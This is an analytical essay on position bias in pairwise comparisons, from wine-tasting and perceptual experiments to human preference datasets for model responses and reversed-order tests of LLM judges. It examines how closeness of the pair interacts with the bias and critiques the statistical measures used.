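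Some researchers use placebo pairs to correct the results for the products they want to compare. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using them to identify and remove consumers who avoid the "no preference" answer. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, instead keep everyone and model the answers to placebo pairs and test pairs together to estimate response bias. The second approach discards less data and avoids treating someone as unreliable because two identical samples happened to taste different.

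### Indecision or a shifted criterion

Experiments with identical options measure the position effect when there is no difference between the options, but not how quickly it fades as the difference grows. Perceptual experiments cover the whole range of differences. Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. One group favours the explanation that people guess when they are undecided, and another favours a shift in the evidence people require.

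Besides running simulations, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana refitted data from experiments that allowed "undecided" as an answer. In one, three observers each completed roughly 900 trials, judging which of two successive displays contained a faint striped patch. When the patch was very faint, "undecided" was the most common answer. One observer's curves for the two orders coincided, while the other two observers' curves were displaced in opposite directions. Those two therefore had a lopsided undecided zone, so order affected even the judgments they made without guessing.

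A second reanalysis shows how much information a forced choice can lose. Two observers compared the lengths of a vertical and a horizontal line, using one answer format (three answers or forced choice) and then the other, with 100 trials per order at each length. A line's orientation affects how long it looks. A model that left out this illusion fitted the three-answer data very badly. It fitted the forced choices almost as well as the correct model did, as long as it included an undecided zone and allowed biased guesses. The biased guesses could reproduce the effect of a real difference in how long the two lines looked.

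The opposing evidence comes from Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*. Participants saw a striped patch for a tenth of a second, tilted by up to two degrees from horizontal. They pressed "up" or "down" to indicate where it pointed relative to an imagined mark on the right. On other trials the imagined mark was on the left, which reversed the correct key for the same tilt. (Some trials used vertical patterns and the left and right keys in the same way.)

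This reversal separates two biases that look the same in ordinary data. A participant who sees level patterns as slightly tilted will switch keys when the mark changes sides. A participant who prefers the "up" key will press it too often with the mark on either side. Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15 preferred one key. In the first experiment, the perceptual bias was on average about three times as large as the key preference. Key preferences were larger in a second experiment with a simpler task, and Linares and colleagues suggest that the heavy demands of the first task had reduced them.

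They then compared explanations for the key preference in 19 sets of answers, each from one participant under one condition. In the first explanation, the constant-shift model with a normal curve, people have a shifted criterion, so they need less evidence to press one key than the other. The second was the indecision model, with guesses that favour one key. On the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises every extra parameter, the shifted-criterion model scored better than the second model in 18 of the 19 sets, and better than a simpler indecision model with a symmetric zone in all 19.

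The result is less decisive than it sounds, because the full indecision model has two more parameters than the shifted criterion. This adds four points to its Akaike score, so it wins only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than two. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that an undecided zone barely changes the fit to forced choices, so the penalty tends to favour the simpler model. Each of the 19 sets had roughly 540 trials, or about 30 for each tilt and each side of the imagined mark. With so few trials, the shifted criterion would usually win even if the participants had often been undecided.

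Linares and colleagues also argue that the indecision model adds an unnecessary complication. About half of their participants showed no key preference, and the model has to assume that all of these people guessed each key equally often. The objection is fair, although people who know they are guessing may well try to balance their answers.

The two groups therefore disagree less than their favoured models suggest. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show that people often use an "undecided" answer when it is offered, which the shifted criterion alone can't explain. But some of their observers also needed less evidence for one answer than for the other, which biased guessing alone doesn't explain. An asymmetric undecided zone is consistent with both findings.

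Linares and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the bias concentrates on close calls. The preference for a key mattered mainly when the tilt was hard to see, a pattern that either a shifted criterion or a biased guess would produce. Under the careless-click model, the preference would have persisted at the clearest tilts, but adding such clicks did not significantly improve the fit for any participant. Adding ordinary lapses, which need not favour a key, did improve the fit in 14 of the 34 sets from the first experiment.

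Forced choices can sometimes reveal indecision directly, if the undecided zone is wide compared with the noise in perception. The curve plotting choices against the gap between the options should then be flat around zero, because people guess throughout the zone and a slightly larger gap doesn't affect their choices. Tünnermann and Scharlau (2018), in *Stuck on a Plateau?*, looked for this flat stretch by asking participants which of two letters had appeared first. They tested 21 time gaps in steps of 10 milliseconds, 240 times each, for a total of 5,040 trials per person, about ten times the usual number.

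For all four participants, including both researchers, a curve with a flat stretch fitted the data much better than one without. Under the indecision model, the edge of the undecided zone was between 12 and 26 milliseconds, and the guesses split almost evenly. But a rival model that doesn't involve indecision fitted slightly better for three of the four. In that model, a second letter that arrives quickly makes the visual system start processing both letters afresh. The experiment did not settle the cause of the flat stretch, even with 5,040 trials per person.

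Their second experiment bears on whether attention sways close comparisons. A faint cue beside one letter, shown before the letter appeared, drew attention to it and made it seem to arrive earlier. This can change the answer when the letters appear close together in time, but at long intervals people are almost always right. An annotator who looks at the left response first might similarly give it an advantage that matters only in close calls. However, the experiment measured perceived timing, not preference. It had only four participants, and for several of them both models produced implausible estimates.

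### From wine and stripes to two long texts

A placebo pair is hard to build from text. Annotators will notice if they are shown the same response twice, whereas drinkers can't see that two glasses hold the same wine. Researchers could instead use two paraphrases, or two responses that one model generated from the same prompt. In the second case, neither response has an advantage on average, but an annotator may still strongly prefer one, so these pairs can't show how people choose when they are indifferent.

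The wine result may also have causes that don't apply to text. The first sip can dull the palate for the second, and the drinker compares the second glass with a memory of the first. Two responses stay on the screen, so the annotator can reread either. Reading order could still change how good a response seems. If both responses contain the same useful fact, the reader learns it from the first, and the second may seem to add less. In that case, position changes the perceived gap in quality, as in the constant-shift model, and the annotator isn't guessing.

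Annotators may also be undecided for a different reason than participants in perceptual experiments. A participant looking at a nearly level pattern can't detect the tilt, but an annotator comparing two long responses may see the differences clearly and be torn because one is more accurate and the other is better written. The perceptual experiments offer no direct evidence on whether a torn annotator relies on position in the same way as one who sees no difference.

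The key reversal used by Linares and colleagues would be easier to borrow. Developers could ask some annotators which response is better and others which is worse. Annotators with a habit of clicking on the left would choose the left response under both questions. If the left response seems better to people because they read it first or more carefully, they would choose it as better and choose the right response as worse. The comparison would be imperfect because the wording might affect how people read, but it could separate a habit of clicking on one side from an effect of position on how good the responses seem.

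These experiments give little basis for predicting which side annotators will favour. People tended to choose the first wine, the right-most stockings and the last whisky, while individual observers in the perceptual studies differed in the direction of their bias. On most screens, people read the left response first, so a tendency to choose the first item would counteract a tendency to choose the right-hand one. Because such biases can cancel out in an average, studies need to report the direction of the average bias separately from the typical size of one annotator's bias.

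## Position effects in human comparisons of model responses

Few researchers have measured position bias in human comparisons of model responses, and most of them report one figure that combines close and clear pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference is more informative because its annotators graded how strongly they preferred a response. Wang and colleagues report how often the response in each position won, both overall and by the weakest grade, so we can check whether the imbalance between positions is larger when annotators saw little difference between the responses.

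### An imbalance in the weakest grade

Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. The remaining labels averaged to zero. Response 2 was rated "slightly better", the weakest grade, in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. The two stronger grades account for the other 1.4 points, although they cover more of the tasks (45% against 33%).

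The published mean can be used to estimate the imbalance separately for "better" and "much better". Labels run from −3 to 3, so an imbalance of one percentage point moves the mean by 0.01 if it is in "slightly better", by 0.02 in "better" and by 0.03 in "much better". The reported mean of 0.0649 therefore implies an imbalance of about 1.4 points (±0.5) for "better" and 0.0 points (±0.3) for "much better", where the margins come from rounding in the published percentages. The reported standard deviation of 1.72 implies that these two grades cover about 28% and 17% of the tasks. Response 2 therefore won 55.6% of the "slightly better" judgments, about 52.5% of the "better" ones and about 50% of the "much better" ones.

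Chance alone is unlikely to explain this decline. The figures cover roughly 9,100 tasks, and the gap between 55.6% in the weakest grade and 51.6% in the two stronger grades combined is more than three standard errors. Tie-breaking would explain the decline, since an annotator who could not decide still had to pick a response and a grade, and might well have picked the second response and the weakest grade.

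### What a uniform shift would do to the grades

Suppose instead that every annotator found Response 2 slightly more appealing than its content deserved, by the same amount on every task. Some tasks would move from "Response 1 slightly better" towards "Response 2 slightly better", but others would move from "Response 2 slightly better" to "Response 2 better", or from there to "Response 2 much better". "Response 2 slightly better" would therefore both gain and lose tasks, while "Response 2 much better" would only gain them and "Response 1 much better" would only lose them.

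How many tasks cross a boundary depends on how many lie near it. Write f(x) for the density of gaps between responses, assumed symmetric around zero, and s for a small shift. For a grade that covers gaps from x₁ to x₂:

Imbalance in the grade ≈ 2s × (f(x₁) − f(x₂))

For the strongest grade there is no upper boundary, so the second term disappears. To see how lopsided the grades become relative to their size, compare the density of gaps of size x in favour of each response after the shift:

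Response 2 : Response 1 = f(x − s) : f(x + s)

If the gaps follow a normal curve with variance τ², this ratio equals e^(2sx/τ²), which rises with x, so stronger preferences should be more lopsided than weak ones. The same holds for any density whose logarithm curves downwards (log-concavity). If the gaps follow a double-exponential curve, which has a sharp peak and longer tails, the ratio is constant and all grades are equally lopsided. With even heavier tails, the stronger grades can be less lopsided.

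The table shows how many points each grade would contribute to the overall 5.1-point imbalance in the HelpSteer2-Preference figures under a uniform shift sized to reproduce that imbalance. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Grade | Observed | Uniform shift, normal gaps | Uniform shift, double-exponential gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Better | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
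| Much better | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the gaps between responses were normally distributed, a uniform shift would give Response 2 about 52% of the slight preferences and 56% of the strong ones, but the observed imbalance is larger among the slight preferences. Even the double-exponential curve puts too little of the imbalance in the weakest grade.

This is consistent with the constant-shift model, even though the placement effect in that model gets smaller as the gap grows. The earlier calculations sorted pairs by the true gap, which position can't change, while HelpSteer2-Preference sorts them by the annotators' answers. A shift in appeal changes the grade in those answers as well as the winner.

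The assumption about the shape of f is hard to check. Nobody knows how large a gap annotators require before they move from "slightly better" to "better", so the number of tasks in each grade doesn't determine f. Heavy tails are also plausible, since most pairs might contain two competent answers of similar quality while a few contain one answer that fails completely. The figures are evidence against a uniform shift only to the extent that gaps are not distributed this way.

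### Stronger models and averaged labels

Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, which could explain the imbalance without any position effect. If those models were better by the same amount on every task, their advantage would have the same effect as a uniform shift and would usually make the strong grades more lopsided. But a stronger model might instead write slightly clearer answers and fail just as often, in which case most of its extra wins would be slight. The concentration in the weakest grade is therefore compatible with a real difference in quality.

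The separate helpfulness ratings also favour the second slot. Response 2 received the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a difference of 5.4 points, about the same as in the preferences. Annotators gave these ratings before they chose between the responses. If they had used position only to break ties in the final choice, the ratings would have been balanced. The advantage for Response 2 therefore probably arose before that choice, whether because the second responses were better written or because reading order made them seem better.

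This does not show that the responses in the second slot were better, because the ratings are not independent of position. The same annotators rated both responses in one task, with both in view. Ratings from people who each saw only one response would be a much better check.

The same confusion between position and quality can arise in other human data. *PerSo* (2026), a study of social intelligence in persuasion scenarios, reports how often human annotators chose each of two options, but warns that the correct option came second in most of the cases they saw. An annotator who was usually right would therefore have appeared to favour the second position.

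Averaging adds a further complication. Annotators could not answer zero, and Wang and colleagues dropped tasks on which the three retained answers were more than two steps apart. A −1 and a 1 are just close enough to survive together, but any mixture of them averages to less than half a step and rounds to zero. Every "slightly better" label based on three answers therefore required all three to favour the same response. (One or two dissenting answers may have been set aside first, since up to five people judged each task.)

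Requiring annotators to agree exaggerates a lean they share on close pairs. If three annotators each independently choose Response 2 with a probability of 55%, all three choose it 16.6% of the time and all three choose Response 1 9.1% of the time. Response 2 then wins 65% of the nonzero labels. It would win 55.6% of them if each annotator chose it just 51.9% of the time. The imbalance in the weakest grade therefore does not measure one annotator's placement effect, which may be considerably smaller.

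A uniform shift still fails as an explanation when grades are averaged. If all annotators share the shift, it has the same effect as moving the whole distribution of gaps, and tasks with stronger average grades still tend to have larger gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed, those tasks would still be more lopsided.

An analyst could use the released data to count how often Response 2 won among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A strong lean toward one position in these pairs, but not in pairs with clearly different ratings, would be better evidence of position bias on close pairs than the strength grades are. It would still not rule out a quality difference too small for the five-point scale to register.

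### Reversed-order repeats with people

Showing each pair in both orders keeps differences in model strength from looking like a position effect, because each response appears once in each slot. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did this as part of a comparison of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote the questions, half about health and personal finance and half about local culture. Annotators worked on smartphones, chose A, B or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason for their choice. Three people judged each pair. The majority answer became the verdict, and three different answers counted as a tie.

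Watts and colleagues duplicated 10% of the pairs with the options flipped, about 1,970 repeats. The human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of them on average, and the researchers conclude that position bias was very low. They also showed each model equally often as A and as B, and found no particular preference for either option. This result is more useful than the near-equal split in a dataset with arbitrary positions, because here the models were balanced across positions before anyone voted.

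The average placement effect was at most about 10 points, because a response can't gain more from its position than the share of verdicts that changed between repeats. The effect was probably much smaller, since ordinary inconsistency also changes verdicts. The verdicts were surprisingly consistent given how often the annotators disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a rough calculation that assumes two equally common answers instead of three, two separate three-person panels with that kappa would reach the same verdict at most 91% of the time, even without position bias. If the same people judged both copies of a pair, some may have remembered their earlier answer, which would make the verdicts more consistent.

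The average is much less informative about near-ties. Suppose that one pair in five was a near-tie and that all the changed verdicts fell on those pairs. Up to half of the near-ties could then have changed verdict with the order, even though 90% of all verdicts stayed the same. Many pairs were probably easy to judge, because the comparison included every pairing of the models chosen for each language, from leading commercial systems to small models with little training in these languages. The tie option also let undecided annotators answer consistently in both orders without picking a response.

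Majority voting also makes a shared position bias look more concentrated on close pairs than it is in the individual choices. In a forced choice under the constant-shift model with b = 0.2, the placement effect between two equally good responses is 10.0 points for a single annotator and 14.9 points for the majority of three such annotators. At a gap of 3, voting instead reduces the effect from 1.8 points to 0.5.

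*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* used individual choices instead. Its human experiment on order had 75 crowd workers, three for each of 25 questions. Each worker judged 15 pairs in both orders and had to choose A or B every time, giving 1,125 reversed-order repeats. The workers also saw a reference answer, and had to double-click one button to reveal A's answer and then another to reveal B's. Everyone was thus instructed to read the answer in the first slot first, which most side-by-side interfaces do not ensure.

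On average, workers chose the same slot in both orders for 20% of pairs, counting only the more common direction (first both times or second both times). Random choice would give about 25% in each direction, so the workers' rate looks reassuringly low.

But a coin-tosser is the wrong standard for workers who can tell good answers from bad ones, and the placement effect is the difference between how often they choose the first slot twice and how often they choose the second slot twice. Workers who chose the first slot twice on 20% of pairs and the second slot twice on 5% would have a placement effect of 15 points, although both figures are below the coin-tosser's 25%. If they also chose the second slot twice on 20% of pairs, the effect would be zero, but they would have been inconsistent on 40% of the repeats. A single figure of 20% is compatible with any effect from 0 to 20 points and does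 not show which slot benefited. With both counts, the same experiment could have measured the average effect to within about four points.

### Why a 50% average can mislead

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, people appear to choose the second response almost exactly half the time because the researchers randomly labelled the responses in each pair A and B after people had judged them. The even split therefore does not measure human position bias. The data came from three public datasets: Community Alignment, a release of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, and PRISM. Removing non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers left 27,734 pairs.

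In PRISM, participants used sliders to rate up to four responses to their opening prompt, so the original screen often didn't have exactly two slots. Researchers who later built pairs from those ratings had to decide which response to label as second.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, does report human choices by screen position. In its experiment, 530 of the original participants each talked to four models at once in a four-panel interface, four times, on different topics. The software randomised the models' positions, and participants ranked the models without knowing which was which. The first to fourth positions received 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of the top ranks. With roughly 2,100 rankings, the last figure is almost four standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, so the fourth position's advantage is probably real.

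The effect is also modest. Models in the fourth position were ranked top about 1.2 times as often as those in the first, whereas shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the last pair almost four times as often as the first. Unlike the stockings, the models in PRISM-X differed from one another, which would make position less likely to decide the outcome, but the two tasks also differ in most other ways. PRISM-X participants could choose which model to talk to first and how long to spend with each, so position may have influenced the conversations as well as the final ranking. The four percentages also don't show how participants would have chosen between two responses.

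Even when placement is truly randomised, the average can hide annotators' biases toward opposite sides. If half the annotators choose the left response on 60% of near-ties and the other half choose it on 40%, the overall share is exactly 50%. Yet each annotator's choice still depends on the side in one near-tie in five, and individual labels are as noisy as they would be if everyone favoured the same side.

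Annotators could lean toward opposite positions and still produce the balanced totals in PARIKSHA, or a 50% share in some future log, so ruling out such leans requires a breakdown by annotator. The average is still enough for some purposes, such as a public ranking. If annotators are assigned at random and their leans cancel, the leans add little more than noise to the ranking. The average is not enough when training on one person's choices to personalise a model, because no other annotators offset that person's lean.

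### What public records could reveal about close pairs

No published human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an independent measure of closeness to estimate the placement effect separately for close and clear pairs. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* collected some of the necessary data when it had six other workers rank 13 models' answers to each of 50 questions, including the 25 used in its order experiment. Their rankings could show which answers were close in quality, at least for pairs in which both models were ranked. If a third of the 1,125 repeats came from close pairs, an analyst could distinguish a placement effect of 10 points from zero in those pairs, but not a much smaller effect.

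Chatbot Arena's public log is far larger. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a release with 1,799,991 votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Each record lists which model was A and which was B, the vote, the time and a code for the voter. Model A appeared on the left and Model B on the right, so the log can be used to calculate a placement effect.

An analyst would first check that each model in a pair appeared on the left about as often as on the right. The analyst would then estimate how evenly matched the two models were from one part of the votes and measure the placement effect in another, because using the same votes for both would let chance differences affect which pairs looked close. The placement effect is the stronger model's share of decisive votes when shown on the left minus its share when shown on the right. In a group of 100,000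 decisive votes, half with the stronger model on each side, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.3 percentage points.

The "tie" button makes it possible to run the test on decisive votes described earlier. A placement effect of zero in every group would be evidence against a shift in appeal. An effect that shrank as the gap between the models grew could come from either a shift in appeal or a lopsided threshold for declaring a tie, and even a log this large wouldn't be enough to tell which.

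"Both are bad" votes should be treated separately from ties. Chen and colleagues model them as votes where neither answer meets the voter's minimum standard, and such a voter may still find one answer much worse than the other. In comparisons between unchanged models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the increase came from decisive votes, not ties. The kinds of comparison that ended in a decisive vote may therefore have changed. An analyst should compare the two arrangements within the same month, which also prevents changes to the website from affecting one arrangement more than the other.

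The voter codes would help to show whether some voters favor the left response and others the right, even if these biases cancel out in the average. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month. Suppose each cast ten decisive votes, with half the voters having a true left share of 55% and the other half 45%. The average would stay at 50%, but left shares would have about 9% more variance between voters than chance alone would produce, a difference of roughly ten standard errors. The codes come from network addresses, so several people may share one, which would partly hide their individual biases.

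Chatbot Arena's check for unusual voters would not identify position bias. Chiang and colleagues compare a voter's choices with earlier votes on the same two models, without using the side on which each model appeared. If the sides are random, this check can't distinguish someone who always clicks left from someone who votes at random.

The main weakness of the large log is that it measures closeness by how evenly matched the two models are overall. Even evenly matched models can give very different answers to the same prompt, so many of their comparisons would have a clear winner. Any concentration of position bias in near-ties would therefore look weaker than it is. An analyst can't correct this by examining individual pairs, because the log doesn't include the prompts or answers.

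Smaller releases do contain the text. Researchers could have new raters score each response on its own, then use the difference in average ratings to measure how close the pair is. The original voter's habits and the original position on the screen could not affect these ratings. If the position effect were 10 points on close pairs and 2 points on clear pairs, about 1,250 decisive votes on each kind of pair would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. The raters' average would still differ from the original voter's view, particularly on matters of taste, so some apparent near-ties would be clear cases for the person who voted.

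Logs from other interfaces would need their own checks, because the two slots may differ in more than position. In Copilot Arena, the upper code suggestion would normally have continued the line the programmer was typing, while the lower one appeared as a separate block. Chi and colleagues repeated the first line in the upper suggestion so that the two looked alike. Otherwise, a preference for either suggestion could have reflected its appearance rather than its position.

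PRISM comes closest to the tasting experiment with identical wines. After the opening prompt, the participant continued with the highest-rated model and, at each later turn, rated two new responses sampled from it. Because both responses came from the same model, neither was better on average, whichever slot it occupied. The 8,011 conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so they should contain about 19,000 such pairs. If the released records preserve the on-screen order, an analyst could measure the average imbalance between the slots to within about 1.5 points, and differences in model strength could not explain it.

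These ratings would also allow a cleaner version of the test that HelpSteer2-Preference allows. Participants rated each response on a slider with a hidden scale from 1 to 100, so the difference between two ratings is much finer than three grades of preference. Without position bias, the differences should be symmetric around zero. A uniform bias would shift all of them towards one slot, including the large ones. If people used position only to break ties, the large differences would stay balanced and only the small ones would favor one slot. However, the slider didn't force people to choose, so they may not have broken ties at all.

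## Reversed-order tests on automated judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a human annotator to choose the better of two responses. Such a judge can compare every pair in both orders cheaply, and if each comparison is a separate request, it has no memory of its earlier verdict. Researchers have therefore tested the link between closeness and position more often on these judges than on people. The results don't establish how people behave, but they show what position bias can look like on close and clear pairs, and how easily an analysis can exaggerate the difference between the two.

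### GPT-4 on close and clear pairs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, pairs of answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and let it pick either answer or declare a tie. They paired GPT-3.5's answers with those of Claude-v1, a model of similar strength, then Vicuna-13B, and finally the much weaker LLaMA-13B. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 wrote both answers, so neither was better on average.

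The table gives percentages of questions. The last column subtracts the changed verdicts that favoured the second answer from those that favoured the first.

| Answers compared by GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Changed, favouring first | Changed, favouring second | Net lean to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5 | 23.8 | 8.8 | 15.0 |
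| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that position bias is more noticeable between models of similar performance. Consistency does rise at every step in the second column, but ordinary inconsistency could also produce this pattern, since it too changes verdicts mostly on close pairs. The net lean removes that noise, and it does not fall steadily. With 80 questions, the first three leans each have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so we can't rank them. The lean did nearly vanish when one model was far better.

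The net lean may also overstate the placement effect, because GPT-4 could declare ties. If it picks the first answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, the placement effect is half as large as when it picks the first answer both times, but a table that counts each case as one changed verdict gives them equal weight.

The three judges in the study (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) always declared a tie between two identical answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports the same result for newer judges, which showed order effects only when one of the two texts displayed citations. But a judge can recognise that two texts are identical, as an annotator would, so the absence of position bias in these controls is little evidence about near-ties between different texts.

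Verdicts stayed the same after the swap in 86% of mathematics comparisons but in only 36% of humanities comparisons. Zheng and colleagues describe the judges as more confident in mathematics and coding, although often wrong. Stability apparently depends on how large the difference looks to the judge, so a confident mistake can be as stable as a correct verdict.

### When inconsistency shrinks the measured gap

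In the largest study of the question, *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. They compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench, and ten models with a human baseline on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks.

They also repeated some comparisons in the same order, which most studies of people don't. Across three repeats, an average of 97% of GPT-4's answers on an MT-Bench pair matched its most common verdict for that pair, so two verdicts in the same order would differ about 6% of the time. When the order was swapped, 18% of verdicts changed. The comparison is rough because the repeats covered a smaller sample, but order rather than noise seems to have caused most of the changes.

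Yet GPT-4 barely leaned to either side overall. Shi and colleagues measure direction with a score called preference fairness, which simplifies to the share of pairs on which the second answer benefited from its position minus the share on which the first did. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench, so the second answer benefited on about 10% of pairs and the first on about 8%. A single judge can favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others, just as different annotators can, and these leanings can cancel out in the average.

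Shi and colleagues found that consistency rose with the quality gap for every judge on both benchmarks. The net lean also tended to shrink as the gap grew, but less clearly, and for the GPT judges on MT-Bench it stayed near zero at every gap. The clearer finding is therefore that verdicts change less often at larger gaps, whichever position the changes favor.

Part of that result follows from how they calculate the gap. Let w be the share of questions that a model wins in both orders, l the share that the baseline wins in both, t the share of consistent ties and i the share on which the verdict changes. Shi and colleagues count ties and changed verdicts as half a win each:

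Overall win rate = w + (t + i)/2

Quality gap = |overall win rate − 1/2| = |w − l|/2

Since w and l together can't exceed 1 − i, the quality gap can't exceed (1 − i)/2, half the consistency rate. If only 40% of a model's comparisons are consistent, its gap is at most 0.20, however good or bad its answers are.

If one model's answers are better than the baseline's on 80% of questions, a judge with no position bias would give a quality gap of 0.30. A judge that follows position on 40% of the questions, whatever the answers contain, would produce consistent wins for the model on 48% and for the baseline on 12%, reducing the gap to 0.18. For a judge that follows position on 80% of the questions, the gap would be 0.06. On a graph of consistency against the quality gap, the three judges would form a rising straight line, even though they all judged the same answers and none relied on position more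 for close pairs. The same pattern could arise within one judge if its reliance on position varied from model to model for reasons unrelated to quality.

Zheng and colleagues proposed counting a verdict as a tie if it changes when the order of the responses is reversed, as a cautious way to declare winners. Shi and colleagues adopted this rule. It works for declaring winners, but using the resulting win rate to explain why verdicts change is circular.

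Position bias can greatly distort a judge's measured preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed choices that older models had made between human-written and model-written descriptions. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where order made no difference. The 63% figure makes this judge's preference look much weaker than the 83% figure does.

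Dropping the changed verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour particular model families, points out that doing so selects pairs by outcome and changes the mix of judges, because some judges have many more consistent pairs than others. Its estimate of family preference roughly tripled when only consistent pairs remained.

### Other measures of closeness

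An alternative is to ask the judge to score each response separately. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) grouped comparisons by the difference between the two scores on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's verdicts often changed with the order of the responses when the scores were within one point, but were relatively stable when they differed by three or more.

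The scores apparently came from GPT-4's own judgments, so they are not independent of its position bias. Small differences are also easier to reverse. A slight change in either score can alter an 8 to 7 result, whereas a three-point lead needs a much larger change. Random variation in the scores would therefore produce the same pattern even without position bias.

The same study's comparison of model pairs avoids this problem because it does not sort answers by the judge's scores. GPT-4 chose Vicuna-13B over ChatGPT in 51.3% of comparisons when Vicuna's answer came first and in 23.8% when it came second, a placement effect of 27.5 percentage points. Against the weaker Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of comparisons in either position.

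ChatGPT, acting as a judge on the same questions, strongly favoured the second answer. Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT was 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Against Alpaca, the rates were 37.5% and 90%, a difference of 52.5 points even though this pair was easy for GPT-4 to judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that position bias may be too weak to change the verdict when quality differs a lot, which fits GPT-4's results but not ChatGPT's.

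The constant-shift model allows for both, since a bias that affects only close pairs when weak also changes many clear decisions when strong. In the earlier example with b = 0.2, the placement effect had nearly vanished at a gap of 3. With b = 2.6, roughly what ChatGPT's verdicts on the closer pair imply, the effect is 86 points at a gap of zero and still 40 points at a gap of 3.

Reversed-order tests can also use pairs with a known correct answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on the 419 pairs of LLMBar, a benchmark built to mislead judges. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four versions of MiniMax-M2. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96). Part of this correlation is automatic, since a judge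 that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders.

The judge may also fail to detect a clear difference even when only one response is correct. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46% of the pairs, so in many of them the two responses may have seemed close to it, or the worse one may have seemed better. The benchmark measures quality independently of the judge, but position bias depends on the gap the judge perceives.

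For *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 2,205 pairs on five criteria, with ties allowed, and then showed the pairs to twelve automated judges in both orders. If the judges relied on position wherever people saw little difference, their position bias should be strongest on the criteria with the most human ties.

The automated judges' lean toward the first response was not largest where people tied most often. People declared a tie in 94.6% of safety judgments, 42.7% of relevance judgments and 38.4% of naturalness judgments, but the lean was largest for relevance, at 20 points, and smallest for naturalness, at 6. The lean was also small in both Hindi and French, although annotators tied on naturalness in 2.5% of Hindi cases and 95.1% of French cases.

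These averages are only a weak test because the criteria differ in more than their share of ties, and because a judge that also declares a tie contributes nothing to the lean. A better analysis would compare, within each criterion, pairs that people called a tie with pairs where they chose a winner. The released labels make this possible, although only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

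The contrast between very unequal models and similar ones therefore remains without the circular measure, at least for judges with moderate position bias. There is not yet comparable evidence for a steady decline across intermediate gaps between models.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges still show position effects, but the best ones rarely choose the same side in both orders. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response both times in 45.7% of comparisons and the second both times in 3.5%. The figures were 2.2% and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.0% and 6.1% for GPT-5, which favored the second response. Gemini's verdict still changed in 13.2% of comparisons when the order was reversed, but three-quarters of those changes were between a tie and a winner rather than from one winner to the other.

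Other audits give only the total share of changed verdicts, which is harder to interpret. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency of 76.2% for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and describes all of it as positional bias. Independent noise can change at most half of all verdicts when there are two possible answers, and two-thirds when there are three, so only Llama3-8B's figure is too high for noise alone to explain.

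*Who Judges Matters* applies the 50% limit explicitly. Its Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of pairs and chose the first response about 88% of the time. A judge that chose the first response 88% of the time regardless of content would reverse 78.9% of pairs (0.88² + 0.12²). Position can therefore account for almost all of Gemma's reversals, and there is little sign that clear pairs were exempt. Llama and Qwen reversed 47.3% and 42.1% of pairs, which is below the limit, so their reversal rates alone can't distinguish bias from noise.

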